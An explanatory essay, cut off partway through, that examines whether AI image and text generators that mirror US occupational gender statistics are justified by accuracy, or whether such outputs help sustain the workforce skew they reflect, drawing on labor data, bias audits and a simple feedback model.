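# Self-fulfilling effects and the accuracy defense of AI outputs that mirror occupational statistics

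## What is the dispute about?

People often ask generative AI systems for pictures or text about someone with a job without saying whether that person is a man or a woman, so the output has to fill the gap. If a system draws engineers as men and writes "she" for nurses, it roughly matches the US workforce, and its makers can defend it as accurate. Critics reply that such output may itself help keep engineering male and nursing female, which would make its accuracy a weaker defense than it seems. The dispute draws on labor statistics, psychology and moral philosophy. Gender is the usual example, but the same questions arise for race, age and disability.

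The request "draw an engineer" does not specify a gender, but a drawing of a person with a face, hair and clothes will look like a man or a woman to most viewers. Text can leave gender open by using "they" or avoiding pronouns, although a long story about a nurse tends to include a "she" or a "he" somewhere. A *default output* is what a system produces when the user has left gender or another trait unspecified. The dispute does not arise when the user specifies the gender, as in "draw a female engineer".

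A portrait of one engineer cannot match a statistic such as 11% of engineers being women. The dispute is therefore about how many of the portraits should show women if a thousand people each ask for an engineer.

### Occupational statistics

An *occupational statistic* is the measured share of a group, such as women, among the people who hold a given job in a given place and year. For the United States, the usual source is the Current Population Survey, a household survey from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that publishes employment figures. In such a survey, members of a sample of households describe their work, and the agency sorts the answers by occupation and scales the counts to estimate the whole population. The BLS also surveys employers, but according to the monthly release *Employment Situation February 2026* (2026), that survey measures employment, hours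 and earnings by industry, so it does not show who works in a given occupation, such as engineering.

In 2025, women made up 11.2% of mechanical engineers, 87.3% of registered nurses and 50.7% of photographers, according to household survey figures in the BLS table set *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*. These are eleven-month averages because the federal government shutdown prevented data collection for October, and BLS warns that they are not strictly comparable with other years.

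The BLS tables have no single row for "engineer". Women made up 10.1% of electrical and electronics engineers, 21.8% of civil engineers, 24.9% of chemical engineers, and 19.3% of workers in architecture and engineering occupations taken together. A developer who wants to match the statistic for "draw an engineer" must first pick a row, and the target share of women ranges from about one in ten to one in four depending on that choice. For some jobs, such as nuclear engineers, there is no percentage to match because BLS publishes none for occupations with fewer than about 50,000 workers, and there are only 7,000 nuclear engineers.

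The figures also go out of date, so a picture of a profession is accurate only for a particular year and country. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM) used the same survey's annual supplement to compare workers aged 25 to 54 over fifty years, and found that the gender split had changed a great deal in some occupations and hardly at all in others.

### Where the skew in the outputs comes from

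AI models can learn gender patterns in occupations from their training data without anyone instructing them to. A language model learns from a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, by predicting the next word and adjusting its internal numbers when it is wrong. If sentences about nurses continue with "she" far more often than "he", the model makes fewer errors by giving "she" the higher probability, so training pushes it to do that. Image generators learn from captioned pictures. If most photographs with "engineer" in the caption show men, training likewise teaches them to associate the word with male faces.

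*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) described a related effect in GPT-3, a language model of that time. A model that imitates human text repeats whatever is common in its data, whether or not it is true, so GPT-3 also repeated common misconceptions, for instance that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

This matters for the accuracy defense because web data can misrepresent the workforce. The data includes stock photographs, old news stories and fiction, so the share of women among pictures of engineers can differ from their share among real engineers. The method of generation can widen the gap. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 87% after "the nurse", which is almost exactly the BLS figure. If the system always picks the most likely word, it will write "she" every time, and its output will include no male nurses, even though about one in eight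 real nurses is a man. Developers can change these defaults with further training or hidden instructions, so the defaults depend on more than the skew in the data.

### Three standards

*Mirroring* means giving each group the same share of default outputs as it has in the occupational statistic. An image generator mirrors the statistic for mechanical engineers if about 11 of every 100 pictures show women. A generator that draws a man every time does not mirror it, even though each picture alone shows an ordinary mechanical engineer. A *diversified default* is a default output that developers have deliberately made more varied than the statistic or the training data.

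Whether and how far to diversify depends on the standard one applies. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, sort the literature on image generation into three positions and illustrate them with a request for ten pictures of chief executives. About 10% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies are women. "Proportional equality" matches that statistic, so one of the ten pictures shows a woman. "Uniform equality" requires parity, so five do. "Substantive equality" over-represents the smaller group, and in their example all ten pictures show women, which makes the set as uniform as one showing only men.

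Applied to the three occupations above, the standards give these results for 100 default pictures:

| Occupation | Match the statistic | Show parity | Over-represent the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical engineer | 11 women, 89 men | 50 women, 50 men | more than 50 women |
| Registered nurse | 87 women, 13 men | 50 women, 50 men | more than 50 men |
| Photographer | 51 women, 49 men | 50 women, 50 men | more than 50 men |

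For photographers, the statistic is so close to parity that the choice between them hardly matters. It matters more the further an occupation is from balance. The last column follows the rule Richter and colleagues use to classify answers in their experiment, which counts the smaller group as over-represented once it passes one half. Many possible policies fall between the columns. For example, a system that drew 30 women among 100 mechanical engineers would have a diversified default but would meet none of the three standards.

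The benchmark researchers choose when they test an image generator for bias largely determines what they find. Cho, Zala and Bansal (2023), whom Richter and colleagues place in the parity camp, used the mean absolute deviation from an even split, which is the average distance between each gender's share of the pictures and one half. If one of ten pictures of mechanical engineers shows a woman, the deviation is |0.1 − 0.5| = 0.4 for women and |0.9 − 0.5| = 0.4 for men, so the mean is 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5. Measured against the BLS share of 0.112 for women, the same pictures are off by only 0.012, which is as close as ten pictures can get.

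Some AI outputs fail even the standard of matching occupational statistics. Studies that compared generated pictures of Australian medical students and pharmacists with the country's real figures found too many white men in the pictures. A developer who defends outputs by appealing to workforce statistics also has to accept that outputs more skewed than the workforce are inaccurate.

Some people advocate over-representation, but it rarely appears in the testing literature. Friedrich and colleagues (2024) suggested that temporarily showing a group more often than its numbers warrant, in advertisements for example, could raise awareness of discrimination. Google went some way in this direction with its Gemini image generator, which notoriously diversified pictures of German soldiers of the Second World War. Richter and colleagues observe that authors who adopt one of the standards seldom argue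 for it. American users in their own experiment mostly leaned towards what they believed the statistic to be, but the researchers concede that this preference does not settle what is right.

### Truthful and honest systems

"Accurate" can mean at least two things here, and Evans and colleagues supply the terms. A *truthful* system makes only statements that match the world. An *honest* system makes only statements that match what it believes, or, for readers who hesitate to give a machine beliefs, what it internally represents. In their notation, with S standing for any statement:

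- Truthful: for all S, states(S) ⟹ is_true(S)
- Honest: for all S, states(S) ⟹ believes(S)

Honesty and truthfulness differ when a model's internal representation is wrong. Suppose a model trained on web photographs internally estimates that 3% of American mechanical engineers are women, when the true figure is about 11%. If it tells a user "about 3%", its answer is honest but false. If further training taught it to write "about 11%" without changing the internal estimate, its answer would be true but dishonest. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard, partly because a checker can compare a statement with the facts without working out what an AI system believes. They also worry that a rule requiring only honesty would reward systems for coming to believe convenient falsehoods.

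Both definitions concern statements in language. Richter and colleagues apply them to pictures, counting a set of images as truthful when it follows current statistics, and they add fairness as a separate consideration that may favor different images. This extension is natural, but it assumes that images make statements. Evans and colleagues note that a system which makes no statements and has no beliefs satisfies their definitions trivially. If a drawing of an engineer states nothing about engineers in general, then a generator could draw only men, or only women, without violating either definition, and truthfulness would give no reason to mirror occupational statistics.

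Evans and colleagues base their truthfulness standard on what a system states, not on the consequences, because tracing the harm from a statement through later events is difficult and expensive. The sentence "89% of mechanical engineers are men" therefore meets this standard even if it discourages a girl who reads it. Critics of mirroring start from that possible effect on the reader.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies

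Their main idea is older than AI. In 1948 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a "false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way that makes the "originally false conception come true". He built on the Thomas theorem, named after W. I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas: if people define a situation as real, it has real consequences.

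Merton illustrated the self-fulfilling prophecy with a run on an invented bank. One Wednesday, its president notices about two dozen factory workers in line at the tellers' windows when they should be at work. In the summary by Everyday Sociology Blog's *The Sociology Everyone Knows* (2019), the crowd has turned up at the same time by chance, but the sight of it makes people fear that the bank is in trouble. Frightened depositors come to withdraw their money, which lengthens the line and makes the rumor more believable. Because a bank lends out most of what it takes in, it cannot pay everyone at once, and by the end of the day a sound bank has failed. Anyone who predicted the failure can now cite it as proof, a false vindication that Merton called a "reign of error". According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, Merton mainly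 applied the concept to racial discrimination.

Merton's definition does not quite fit the engineer example, because it requires the prophecy to be false at the start, and mechanical engineering was mostly male long before image generators existed. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, use a broader notion, a prediction that brings about its own truth, which can include predictions that were never false. On their account, the outcome comes about because of how people or machines use the prediction. For default outputs, the suspected process is that pictures shape ideas about who does a job, those ideas affect who applies and who gets hired, and these changes affect next year's statistic, which the next batch of pictures again matches. Each step is an empirical claim, and any of these effects could turn out to be weak or absent.

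The accuracy defense is the view that default AI outputs are justified when they match the shares of men and women in occupational statistics, because they then reflect the workforce truthfully. On this view, a developer who departs from the statistics replaces a fact with an ideal and owes users a reason.

Critics of the accuracy defense can accept that every figure is correct. They argue that if AI outputs help produce the occupational skew they mirror, then the outputs partly cause the match between the two, and the match supports mirroring less than it seems to.

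## What is the accuracy defense, and which outputs does it cover?

A correct employment figure does not by itself tell a developer what to draw. To get from the figure to the picture, the accuracy defense also needs claims about users, developers and the origin of the skew. At its strongest, it runs like this:

1. A user who asks for a worker and leaves gender open wants to see the world as it is.
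2. The occupational statistic is the best available record of who does the job.
3. A developer who departs from the statistic puts personal or company values in its place, and the user did not ask for those values.
4. The skew in the statistic is society's doing. It comes from schooling, hiring and people's own choices, and AI outputs do not cause it.
5. A developer is justified in giving users what they want, without adding further values, unless the outputs themselves cause harm.
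6. Therefore, a developer is justified in making default outputs match the occupational statistic.

A self-fulfilling prophecy would make premise 4 false, and the exception for harm in premise 5 might then apply.

The conclusion permits mirroring but does not forbid anything else. Some defenders hold the stronger view that departing from the statistic is wrong, and their argument depends much more on premise 3.

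### What users want

The most direct evidence for premise 1 is the experiment by Richter and colleagues. They recruited 719 people representative of the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant first answered fifteen questions about American statistics, such as how many of ten firefighters are men. Six were about the gender split among chief executives, firefighters, nurses, "kindergartners" (evidently kindergarten teachers), thieves and terrorists. The other nine, on topics such as depression, were meant to hide the study's purpose.

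The researchers then assigned each participant to one of the six categories and showed them eleven AI-generated images of ten people each. The number of women rose from zero to ten across the images, or fell from ten to zero. Participants chose the gender split they found appropriate.

Each person gave both answers, so the researchers could compare what people wanted with what they believed. In 26% of responses, what the participant wanted exactly matched their own estimate of reality. Participants chose parity for a category they believed to be skewed in only 5% of responses, and gave the smaller group a majority in 12%. In another 14%, they wanted only the dominant gender in a category they believed to be mixed. Most of the remaining responses kept the dominant gender in the majority, but at a somewhat different share from the participant's estimate.

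Many of the inexact answers missed the estimate by ten percentage points, the smallest step on the scale. Richter and colleagues suspect that some of these participants were trying to repeat their estimate but had forgotten it after fifteen questions, so they treat 26% as a lower bound. That is plausible, but a near miss can also be deliberate. For chief executives, only 18% of responses matched exactly, while 43% reduced the male majority without ending it. On average, both men and women wanted the share of men among the pictured executives to be 14 points lower than their estimate of the real share. Preferences for nurses and terrorists were also more balanced than the estimates, while those for firefighters stayed close to them.

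The evidence therefore gives Premise 1 qualified support. People mostly start from reality as they perceive it, and this held for both women and men and for participants who scored low on a scale of sexist attitudes. For chief executives, though, the average participant preferred a moderately diversified default. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* reports similarly mixed results. Fewer than 5% of participants preferred counter-stereotypic images, and most preferred either accurate or more balanced ones.

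Richter and colleagues report telling participants that AI had generated the images and asking which representation was appropriate. They mention no warning that such images might influence anyone's beliefs or career, which is the critics' main worry. The results therefore show what users want when nobody has raised the possibility of influence. Someone who prefers realistic pictures of engineers might or might not keep that preference after hearing that such pictures discourage girls. The researchers add that people might change their preferences after reflecting on the principles involved, and they leave possible feedback loops between AI images and users' expectations to future work.

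### Whose values?

The US government has adopted a version of premise 3. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). In it he counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the ways diversity, equity and inclusion policies distort AI. He directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

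The order supports occupational mirroring less than that phrase suggests. Its main example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. Historical evidence can show that a picture of George Washington is wrong, but no such evidence settles what "an engineer" looks like. Richter and colleagues make the same distinction between historical requests and generic ones. The truth-seeking principle applies to prompts "seeking factual information or analysis", and a request for a drawing of a nurse may not be such a prompt.

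The binding rules mostly don't cover image generators. Vought (2025), the director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to carry out the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. When agencies buy image tools, he asks them to use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documentation to require from the seller.

Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build ideological judgments into a language model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order lets sellers meet the transparency requirement by disclosing, for example, the model's hidden instructions. A developer who openly explained a diversified default might therefore comply. Richter and colleagues similarly say that designers may put an ideal ahead of users' preferences but should state the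 value judgment openly.

Critics answer premise 3 by pointing out that mirroring is also a choice. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use BLS figures to measure language models but decline to treat the figures as an ideal, because they reflect past inequities and matching them can make those inequities seem natural. A defender can reply that anyone can look up a published statistic, while people who reject it must choose among many ideals, such as 30% or 50% women. This is a good reply when it is clear which statistic to look up.

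Premise 4 faces an objection even if AI changes nothing, because people sometimes have reason to help correct an injustice they did not cause. Richter and colleagues mention two classic arguments for affirmative action. Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that it compensates for exclusion from workplaces, and Thomas Nagel argues that it can serve the common good without violating justice. Such arguments could justify a diversified default, but they do not show that mirroring is impermissible, so a defender of the modest conclusion can accept them.

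### The typical worker and the whole workforce

Suppose women hold 20% of the jobs in an occupation. A system that always draws the typical worker will never draw a woman, while one that samples in proportion to the workforce will draw a woman in about 20% of its pictures.

Both systems are accurate in some sense. If the task were to guess the gender of one randomly chosen worker, always guessing "man" would be right 80% of the time. Guessing in proportion would be right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. For a single guess, then, always choosing the majority works better. The accuracy defense, however, appeals to the make-up of the workforce, which only the proportional system reproduces. (Whether a single picture claims anything about the workforce is a separate question.)

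Some users want the typical worker. Richter and colleagues suggest that the 14% who chose only the dominant gender were looking for a paradigmatic example of the category. A designer who needs an instantly recognizable icon may want the same. The reason in both cases is usefulness, and it would apply whether women held 20% or 40% of the jobs.

Proportional sampling can surprise users as well. If a system returns four independent pictures at a time, the chance that all four show men is 0.8⁴ = 0.4096, or about 41%. The full distribution is:

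| Women in a set of four | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% |
| 1 | 41.0% |
| 2 | 15.4% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.2% |

A user who sees four men therefore cannot tell whether the system mirrors the statistic or never draws women. If it mirrors the statistic, the user would need to see fourteen pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one woman. For mechanical engineers, 11.2% of whom are women, 62% of four-picture sets from such a system would be all male.

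A developer could plan the sets instead of drawing each picture independently. If four of every five sets include one woman, women appear in four of the twenty pictures, still exactly 20%, but only 20% of the sets are all male. Even a developer who fully accepts the statistic must decide how to distribute pictures of the minority across users.

Most language models tested so far behave more like the system that always draws the typical worker. Van der Linden and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for over 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. The required format included a gender field, so the models had to choose a gender for each worker. In the median occupation, the most common gender accounted for 100% of the profiles from DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% from GPT-4 and 89% from Gemini.

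They also measured variety with entropy, which is 0 when every worker has the same gender and 1 when the split is even. The real occupations averaged 0.66, while the models averaged between 0.15 and 0.45. The test used a single prompt wording, and providers have since retired some of the model versions, so the exact figures may not hold for other prompts or newer systems.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the profiles showed the gender that is in the minority in the real job. In 20 of those 27, the profiles were mostly women and the job is mostly male. Women are 23% of chefs in the BLS data, but all four models produced mostly female chefs. Gemini made 78% of its engineers women, compared with 15% in the data. Van der Linden and colleagues consider this consistent with deliberate tuning for diversity. The accuracy defense covers Gemini's engineer profiles no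 better than it covers an all-male set.

Varied outputs can also be inaccurate. Gemini's profiles were nearly as racially varied as the real workforce, yet they greatly under-represented white workers, and 99.9% of the housekeepers it generated were Hispanic.

Image generators can show a similar pattern. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) describes a set of AI-generated pictures in which Midjourney depicted a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations. Most of the 11 were jobs that women dominate in the BLS data. In this dataset, a picture counts as matching the stereotype when it shows the job's majority gender. A system that always drew the majority gender would get a perfect score on that measure but never show a job's minority gender.

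### Which workforce should the output match?

Even a system that samples perfectly needs a target statistic, which depends on the reference population, the group of workers being counted. The 10% share of women among chief executives, for example, covers only Fortune 500 companies. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) gives 31% for chief executives in the 2023 BLS household survey, which includes the heads of much smaller organizations. Participants in the study by Richter and colleagues guessed about 20%. A set of ten executives with one woman and a set with three can both be accurate, and the prompt "draw a CEO" does not specify which workforce the user had in mind.

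Like "engineer", other broad job titles have no single obvious figure. Gupta and Brown compared pictures of "scientists" with a BLS category that is 48% female, which they say combines physicists (about 20% women) with psychologists (about 75%). For "cleaner", they averaged janitors (about 29% women) with maids and housekeepers (about 89%) and got 46%, which doesn't describe either group well.

The choice of which country's statistics to compare against matters because many systems serve users around the world. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared AI-generated pictures with Finnish statistics and noted that some professions would fall into a different category in other countries. The choice can also change how exaggerated an output appears. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) tested commercial image generators on jobs with a male stereotype.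 Men appeared in 93.0% of the pictures but made up 81.1% of the workers in US data and 84.5% in global data. The pictures therefore overstated men's share by 11.9 percentage points against the US data and 8.5 against the global data.

A developer must also choose whether an output should reflect everyone now in an occupation or only the people entering it. Suppose an occupation has 10,000 workers, 20% of them women. Each year 400 people leave, including 40 women, and 400 join, including 160 women. Women are 40% of the newcomers, but after a year they are only 21.2% of the occupation. For a picture of "an experienced engineer", the natural reference would be the whole workforce or its older members. For a brochure about starting a career, the newcomers may be a better reference, and using them doubles the target share of women while remaining accurate.

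To match a statistic, someone has to choose which country, year and group it should describe, and several choices can be reasonable. This weakens the claim that matching a statistic keeps the developer's values out. But no sensible reference population would make half of American mechanical engineers women, so a developer who shows equal numbers of men and women needs a reason other than accuracy about the present.

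### Outputs that match no reasonable statistic

Some outputs differ from workforce statistics by more than any choice of reference can explain. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures, 100 for each of 20 occupations in each of four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of freely available image generators. All four were released before 2025. Women appeared in only 1–18% of the pictures of scientists, depending on the model, but made up 48% of scientists in the workforce data. The 18% is close to women's share of physicists alone, but "scientist" usually has a broader meaning. Women appeared in 8–20% of the pictures of cleaners, below even their 29% share of janitors.

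The older models also showed mostly men in some jobs held mostly by women. Women are 82% of social workers in the data but 22% of those in one model's pictures of social workers. Across the ten occupations that Gupta and Brown classed as historically female, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. An automatic classifier judged the gender of each face, and one of the researchers checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 48. That is a weak check, but errors of a few percent could not produce gaps this large.

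Contreras found smaller errors in the 13 commercial systems, which he tested in July and August 2025. Across 75 jobs, the share of men in the pictures had a correlation of 0.87 with their share in US data. A high correlation means that a system ranks jobs in roughly the right order, but the shares can still be wrong. For jobs without a strong gender stereotype, men were about half of the workers but 68.3% of the people pictured. Premise 4 cannot justify that gap, because the workforce data show almost no skew in these jobs to reproduce.

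In jobs stereotyped as female, by contrast, men were 17.0% of workers in US data and 22.5% of the people pictured, a difference that was not statistically significant. Contreras describes this as an under-representation of men, but his averages show a slightly higher share of men in the pictures than in the workforce. The comparison deserves some caution because his employer, Aymara, makes the testing tool and he used language models to look up the labor statistics.

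Averages across jobs can also hide mismatches. Runway's Gen-4 drew men in 46.7% of its pictures overall, but in 96% of those for stereotypically male jobs and 4% of those for stereotypically female jobs. This was the strongest overall exaggeration of the 13 systems. Amazon's Nova Canvas drew men in 64% of the pictures for the stereotypically male jobs and 37.5% of those for the stereotypically female jobs. Contreras scored it as the fairest system because he measured fairness by closeness to parity. Compared with the workforce, it showed too many women in the male jobs and too many men in the female ones.

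Some outputs come close to the statistics. Amazon's Titan Image Generator drew men in 75%, 60% and 20% of its pictures for male-stereotyped, unstereotyped and female-stereotyped jobs, compared with 81%, 50% and 17% in US data. It also refused nine of the 75 requests, mostly for authority figures, so its percentages are based on few pictures. *The Digital Mirror* found that pictures from Ideogram fell within the Finnish range for all five groups of occupations, from those with under 10% women to those with over 90%. Some of these ranges are wide, so Ideogram's pictures could fall within them and still miss the exact share for a particular job. DALL·E 3, an older OpenAI system, did much worse, drawing women in only 46.8% of the pictures for jobs that are more than 90% female.

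The accuracy defense therefore does not justify simply leaving a model as trained. A developer who relies on it has to test the outputs for each occupation and often change them. If a model draws only men for an occupation in which 20% of workers are women, changing it to draw women 20% of the time is an intervention, even though the aim is to match the present workforce.

The accuracy defense also does not cover everything in a picture or story. In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot* points out that there is no census of character traits to compare with AI-generated text. If a system writes that its female nurses are gentle and its male engineers are brilliant, a developer can check the numbers of women and men against the BLS tables, but those tables have no figures for gentleness or brilliance.

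## How could an output help cause the statistic it mirrors?

The accuracy defense holds that AI outputs do not cause the skew in the workforce. King and Mertens divide a self-fulfilling prophecy into four elements: someone treats a prediction as credible, someone uses it, the system it concerns is sensitive to that use, and the predicted outcome comes about as a result. With these elements, we can separately check each step by which pictures might affect the workforce.

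Their main example is an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968. Teachers at an elementary school learned that a test had picked out pupils who were about to "bloom" intellectually. In fact the researchers had chosen about 20% of the children at random. Eight months later, those children had gained more on an IQ test than the others. The teachers believed the prediction and presumably taught the chosen pupils differently, and the pupils responded. (King and Mertens also cite a later review that warns against overstating such effects.)

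### The four elements applied to a picture

On this account, people treat a prediction as credible when they treat it as information they can rely on. They may do so without good evidence, because the source has a good reputation, others rely on it, or no other prediction is available. People are more likely to rely on AI pictures because they are readily available. A teacher making a careers poster, for example, can generate a picture of an engineer in seconds.

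However, the teacher relies on the picture as an illustration, not as information about who becomes an engineer. King and Mertens describe a prediction as something that can turn out true or false and that carries more weight than a guess. A picture of an invented man in a hard hat is not clearly true or false. King and Mertens allow predictions about present facts that nobody has checked, so the content could be "engineers are mostly men", but the viewer has to supply it. Merton's phrase "definition of the situation" suits pictures better, because a picture can present something as normal without forecasting anything. King and Mertens find the phrase peculiar and replace it with "prediction".

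Employing a prediction means using or relying on it, which includes publishing it or merely forming an expectation. The teacher who hangs up the poster employs the picture, and so does a pupil who comes to expect engineers to be men. One poster cannot change a national statistic, so default pictures would have to work collectively, through many predictions and many uses, as in a bank run. King and Mertens mention such collective prophecies in a footnote but leave them out of their account. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin (2025) similarly separate predictions that affect the individual they are about from models with diffuse effects on whole populations. They note that diffuse effects are often unintended and hard to anticipate precisely.

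A prediction can change the outcome it predicts or only how that outcome is measured. King and Mertens call these substantive and interpretive sensitivity. For example, a teacher who thinks a student is promising may assign harder exercises, so that the student learns more, or may only grade the same work more generously. Crime figures are open to the interpretive kind, since extra patrols record more offenses even when people behave as before. Occupational statistics are mostly not, because a woman who works as an engineer will say so in a survey whatever pictures she has seen. Pictures can therefore affect the statistic only by changing who holds the jobs. Interpretation can still matter earlier, for instance when a recruiter thinks less of a good application because the applicant does not fit the usual image of an engineer.

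Finally, people's use of the prediction has to cause the outcome. If a developer takes the share of women in its pictures from a labor survey, the pictures will match the workforce even if nobody looks at them, so the match alone is not evidence that the pictures influenced the workforce.

### Would it have happened anyway?

King and Mertens call a prophecy *transformative* if the outcome would not have happened without it. It is *operative* if the prediction brought about the outcome, but something else would have done so otherwise. They compare an operative prophecy to a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire, which is still a cause of the fire even if lightning would have started a similar one shortly afterward.

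Suppose a girl sees many pictures of male engineers and gives up the idea of becoming an engineer. The pictures were transformative in her case if she would otherwise have applied, and merely operative if her classmates' remarks would have put her off a month later anyway. If she had instead already chosen medicine for other reasons, the pictures played no part in her decision, even though they would have been enough to discourage her. King and Mertens call this a self-securing prophecy and do not count it as self-fulfilling.

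An occupational statistic combines many such decisions, so the label depends on how precisely one describes the outcome. If pictures lowered women's share of a job from 22% to 20%, they were transformative for the exact figure. But they were at most operative for the fact that most of these workers are men, because the job would have been mostly male anyway. Critics who say that AI "makes" engineering male therefore need to show that it produced the male majority, whereas showing that it lowered women's share is enough to support the claim that it slows their entry.

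### Employers, young people and training data

An output could affect who gets hired by shaping employers' expectations. A recruiter who has mostly seen male engineers may expect a good engineer to be a man and call fewer women to interviews. Hiring experiments measure whether employers treat men and women differently. Three Swedish studies described in *Gender discrimination in hiring* found no evidence of discrimination in male-dominated or mixed occupations. In female-dominated occupations, women were 52% more likely than men to get a positive response from employers. *Gender equity in hiring* reports a re-analysis of more than 70 hiring experiments in over 26 countries, which concluded that being a woman can also be a disadvantage in male-dominated professions. Employers' expectations could therefore plausibly help keep nursing mostly female, but the evidence for engineering is mixed.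 These studies don't show where employers get their expectations, and AI pictures would be only one of many sources.

Employers can also affect who applies. According to earlier studies cited in *Balancing Gender Bias in Job Advertisements With Text-Level Bias Mitigation*, explicitly gendered wording discourages qualified people of the other gender from applying. If a language model drafts an advertisement that calls the future engineer "he" and the employer does not notice, the employer could lose female applicants.

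The second route, young people's aspirations, probably matters more for engineering. *Cultural stereotypes as gatekeepers* argues that the gender gap in computer science and engineering comes much more from girls not choosing these fields than from women leaving them. American men entering college were more than four times as likely as women to intend to major in these fields. Even if every woman who planned such a degree had finished it, men would still have been much more likely to graduate with one.

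Children also hold the relevant stereotypes from an early age. In *Gender Stereotypes and Peer Selection in STEM Domains Among Children and Adolescents*, researchers questioned 1,206 participants aged 5 to 17, whose average age was under nine. The participants generally believed that boys are usually better at engineering and technology, but reported no such difference for science or mathematics. A picture in a schoolbook could therefore reinforce an idea that a child already has, years before she chooses a subject, though experiments are needed to show whether AI pictures do this.

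The third route is through training data, when a developer collects generated pictures of engineers from the internet along with photographs of real ones. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that models are more stable under this kind of recycling if they reproduce the proportions in their training data, and if more of the data comes from humans. A generator that mirrored its data would pass on roughly the same skew, whereas one that always drew the majority gender would increase it.

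In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested the effect of training a small language model on its own output. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then had it write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the cycle five times. After each round, they showed the model real biographies and asked it to choose between the right profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. Their bias score measures how much the model's performance differs between men's and women's biographies within each profession.

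When each new biography started with the opening words of a human one, the score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. For example, the model became better at recognizing nurses who were women than nurses who were men. When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the score rose to 18.8 after two rounds but fell back to 13.5 after five. By then the model chose the right profession only 72% of the time, down from 80%, so the lower score may partly reflect a worse model. In two other versions, which restarted from an earlier copy of the model each round, the score ended at 17.9 and 18.9. Three of the four versions ended with clearly more bias. However, the model has only about half a billion parameters, and Proskurina and colleagues warn that much larger systems may behave differently.

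Recycled training data changes later outputs, but it affects the workforce only if those outputs influence employers or young people.

Mirroring can create a feedback loop even without retraining. King and Mertens use the term "outcome feedback loop" for cases where the results of earlier predictions become the data for new ones. If a developer updates the target share every year, the new figure comes from a workforce that last year's pictures may have influenced.

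### A small model of the loop

A simple calculation shows what such a loop could do. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its most important parameter, the influence of AI outputs on who enters a job. The quantities are:

- *p*, women's share of the workers in a job
- *s*, the share of women among new entrants if AI outputs had no influence
- *m*, the share of women that AI outputs show
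- *k*, the weight of AI outputs in determining who enters, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete)
- *d*, the fraction of workers replaced each year

Women's share of the entrants is then (1 − *k*)*s* + *km*, a weighted average of the share there would otherwise have been and the share in the pictures. Next year's workforce combines those who stay with those who enter:

next year's *p* = (1 − *d*)*p* + *d*[(1 − *k*)*s* + *km*]

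The calculation assumes that the size of the workforce is constant and that men and women leave at the same rate.

Suppose women hold 20% of the jobs but would make up 40% of entrants without AI influence, and 5% of workers are replaced each year. Without it, women's share of the workforce rises to 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 40% = 21% after a year. If AI outputs mirror the workforce (*m* = *p*) and have a weight of 0.2, women make up 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36% of entrants, and their share of the workforce rises to only 20.8%.

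A difference of 0.2 percentage points is tiny, but it accumulates. Under mirroring, each year multiplies the gap between *p* and *s* by 1 − *d*(1 − *k*), which gives these results:

| Weight of AI outputs (*k*) | Time for the gap to halve | Women's share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 years | 32.8% |
| 0.2 | 17 years | 31.2% |
| 0.5 | 27 years | 27.9% |
| 1 | never | 20.0% |

As long as *k* is below 1, mirroring only delays the change, and women's share eventually approaches 40%. The share stays at 20% forever only if entrants copy the pictures completely, which is hardly realistic. Mirroring would also slow a decline in women's share if women held 40% of the jobs but made up only 20% of the uninfluenced entrants.

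Outputs that show a fixed share of women have a permanent effect. If the pictures show parity and *k* is 0.2, 42% of each year's entrants are women, and women's share of the workforce approaches that level, slightly above what it would reach without AI. If the pictures show only men, women's share approaches 32%. So at the same weight, a system that always draws the majority gender permanently lowers women's share of the workforce, whereas one that mirrors the workforce only delays its rise.

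If *p* already equals *s*, mirroring changes nothing, whatever the value of *k*. Pictures showing 40% women would push entrants towards the same 40% they would have reached without the pictures. A defender can therefore argue that mirroring has no effect on women's share of mechanical engineers because that share has already settled at the level that schooling, hiring and preferences would produce. Some occupations have kept nearly the same gender split for decades, but a flat trend cannot confirm that a share has settled at this level, because the model gives a constant share both when *p* equals *s* and when *k* equals 1.

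### When the response has a threshold

In the model so far, entrants respond smoothly, so a few more women in the pictures bring in a few more women. People might respond more abruptly. Perhaps girls consider a job only once it looks normal for women to do it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of entrants are women when the pictures show less than 35% women, and 45% are women otherwise.

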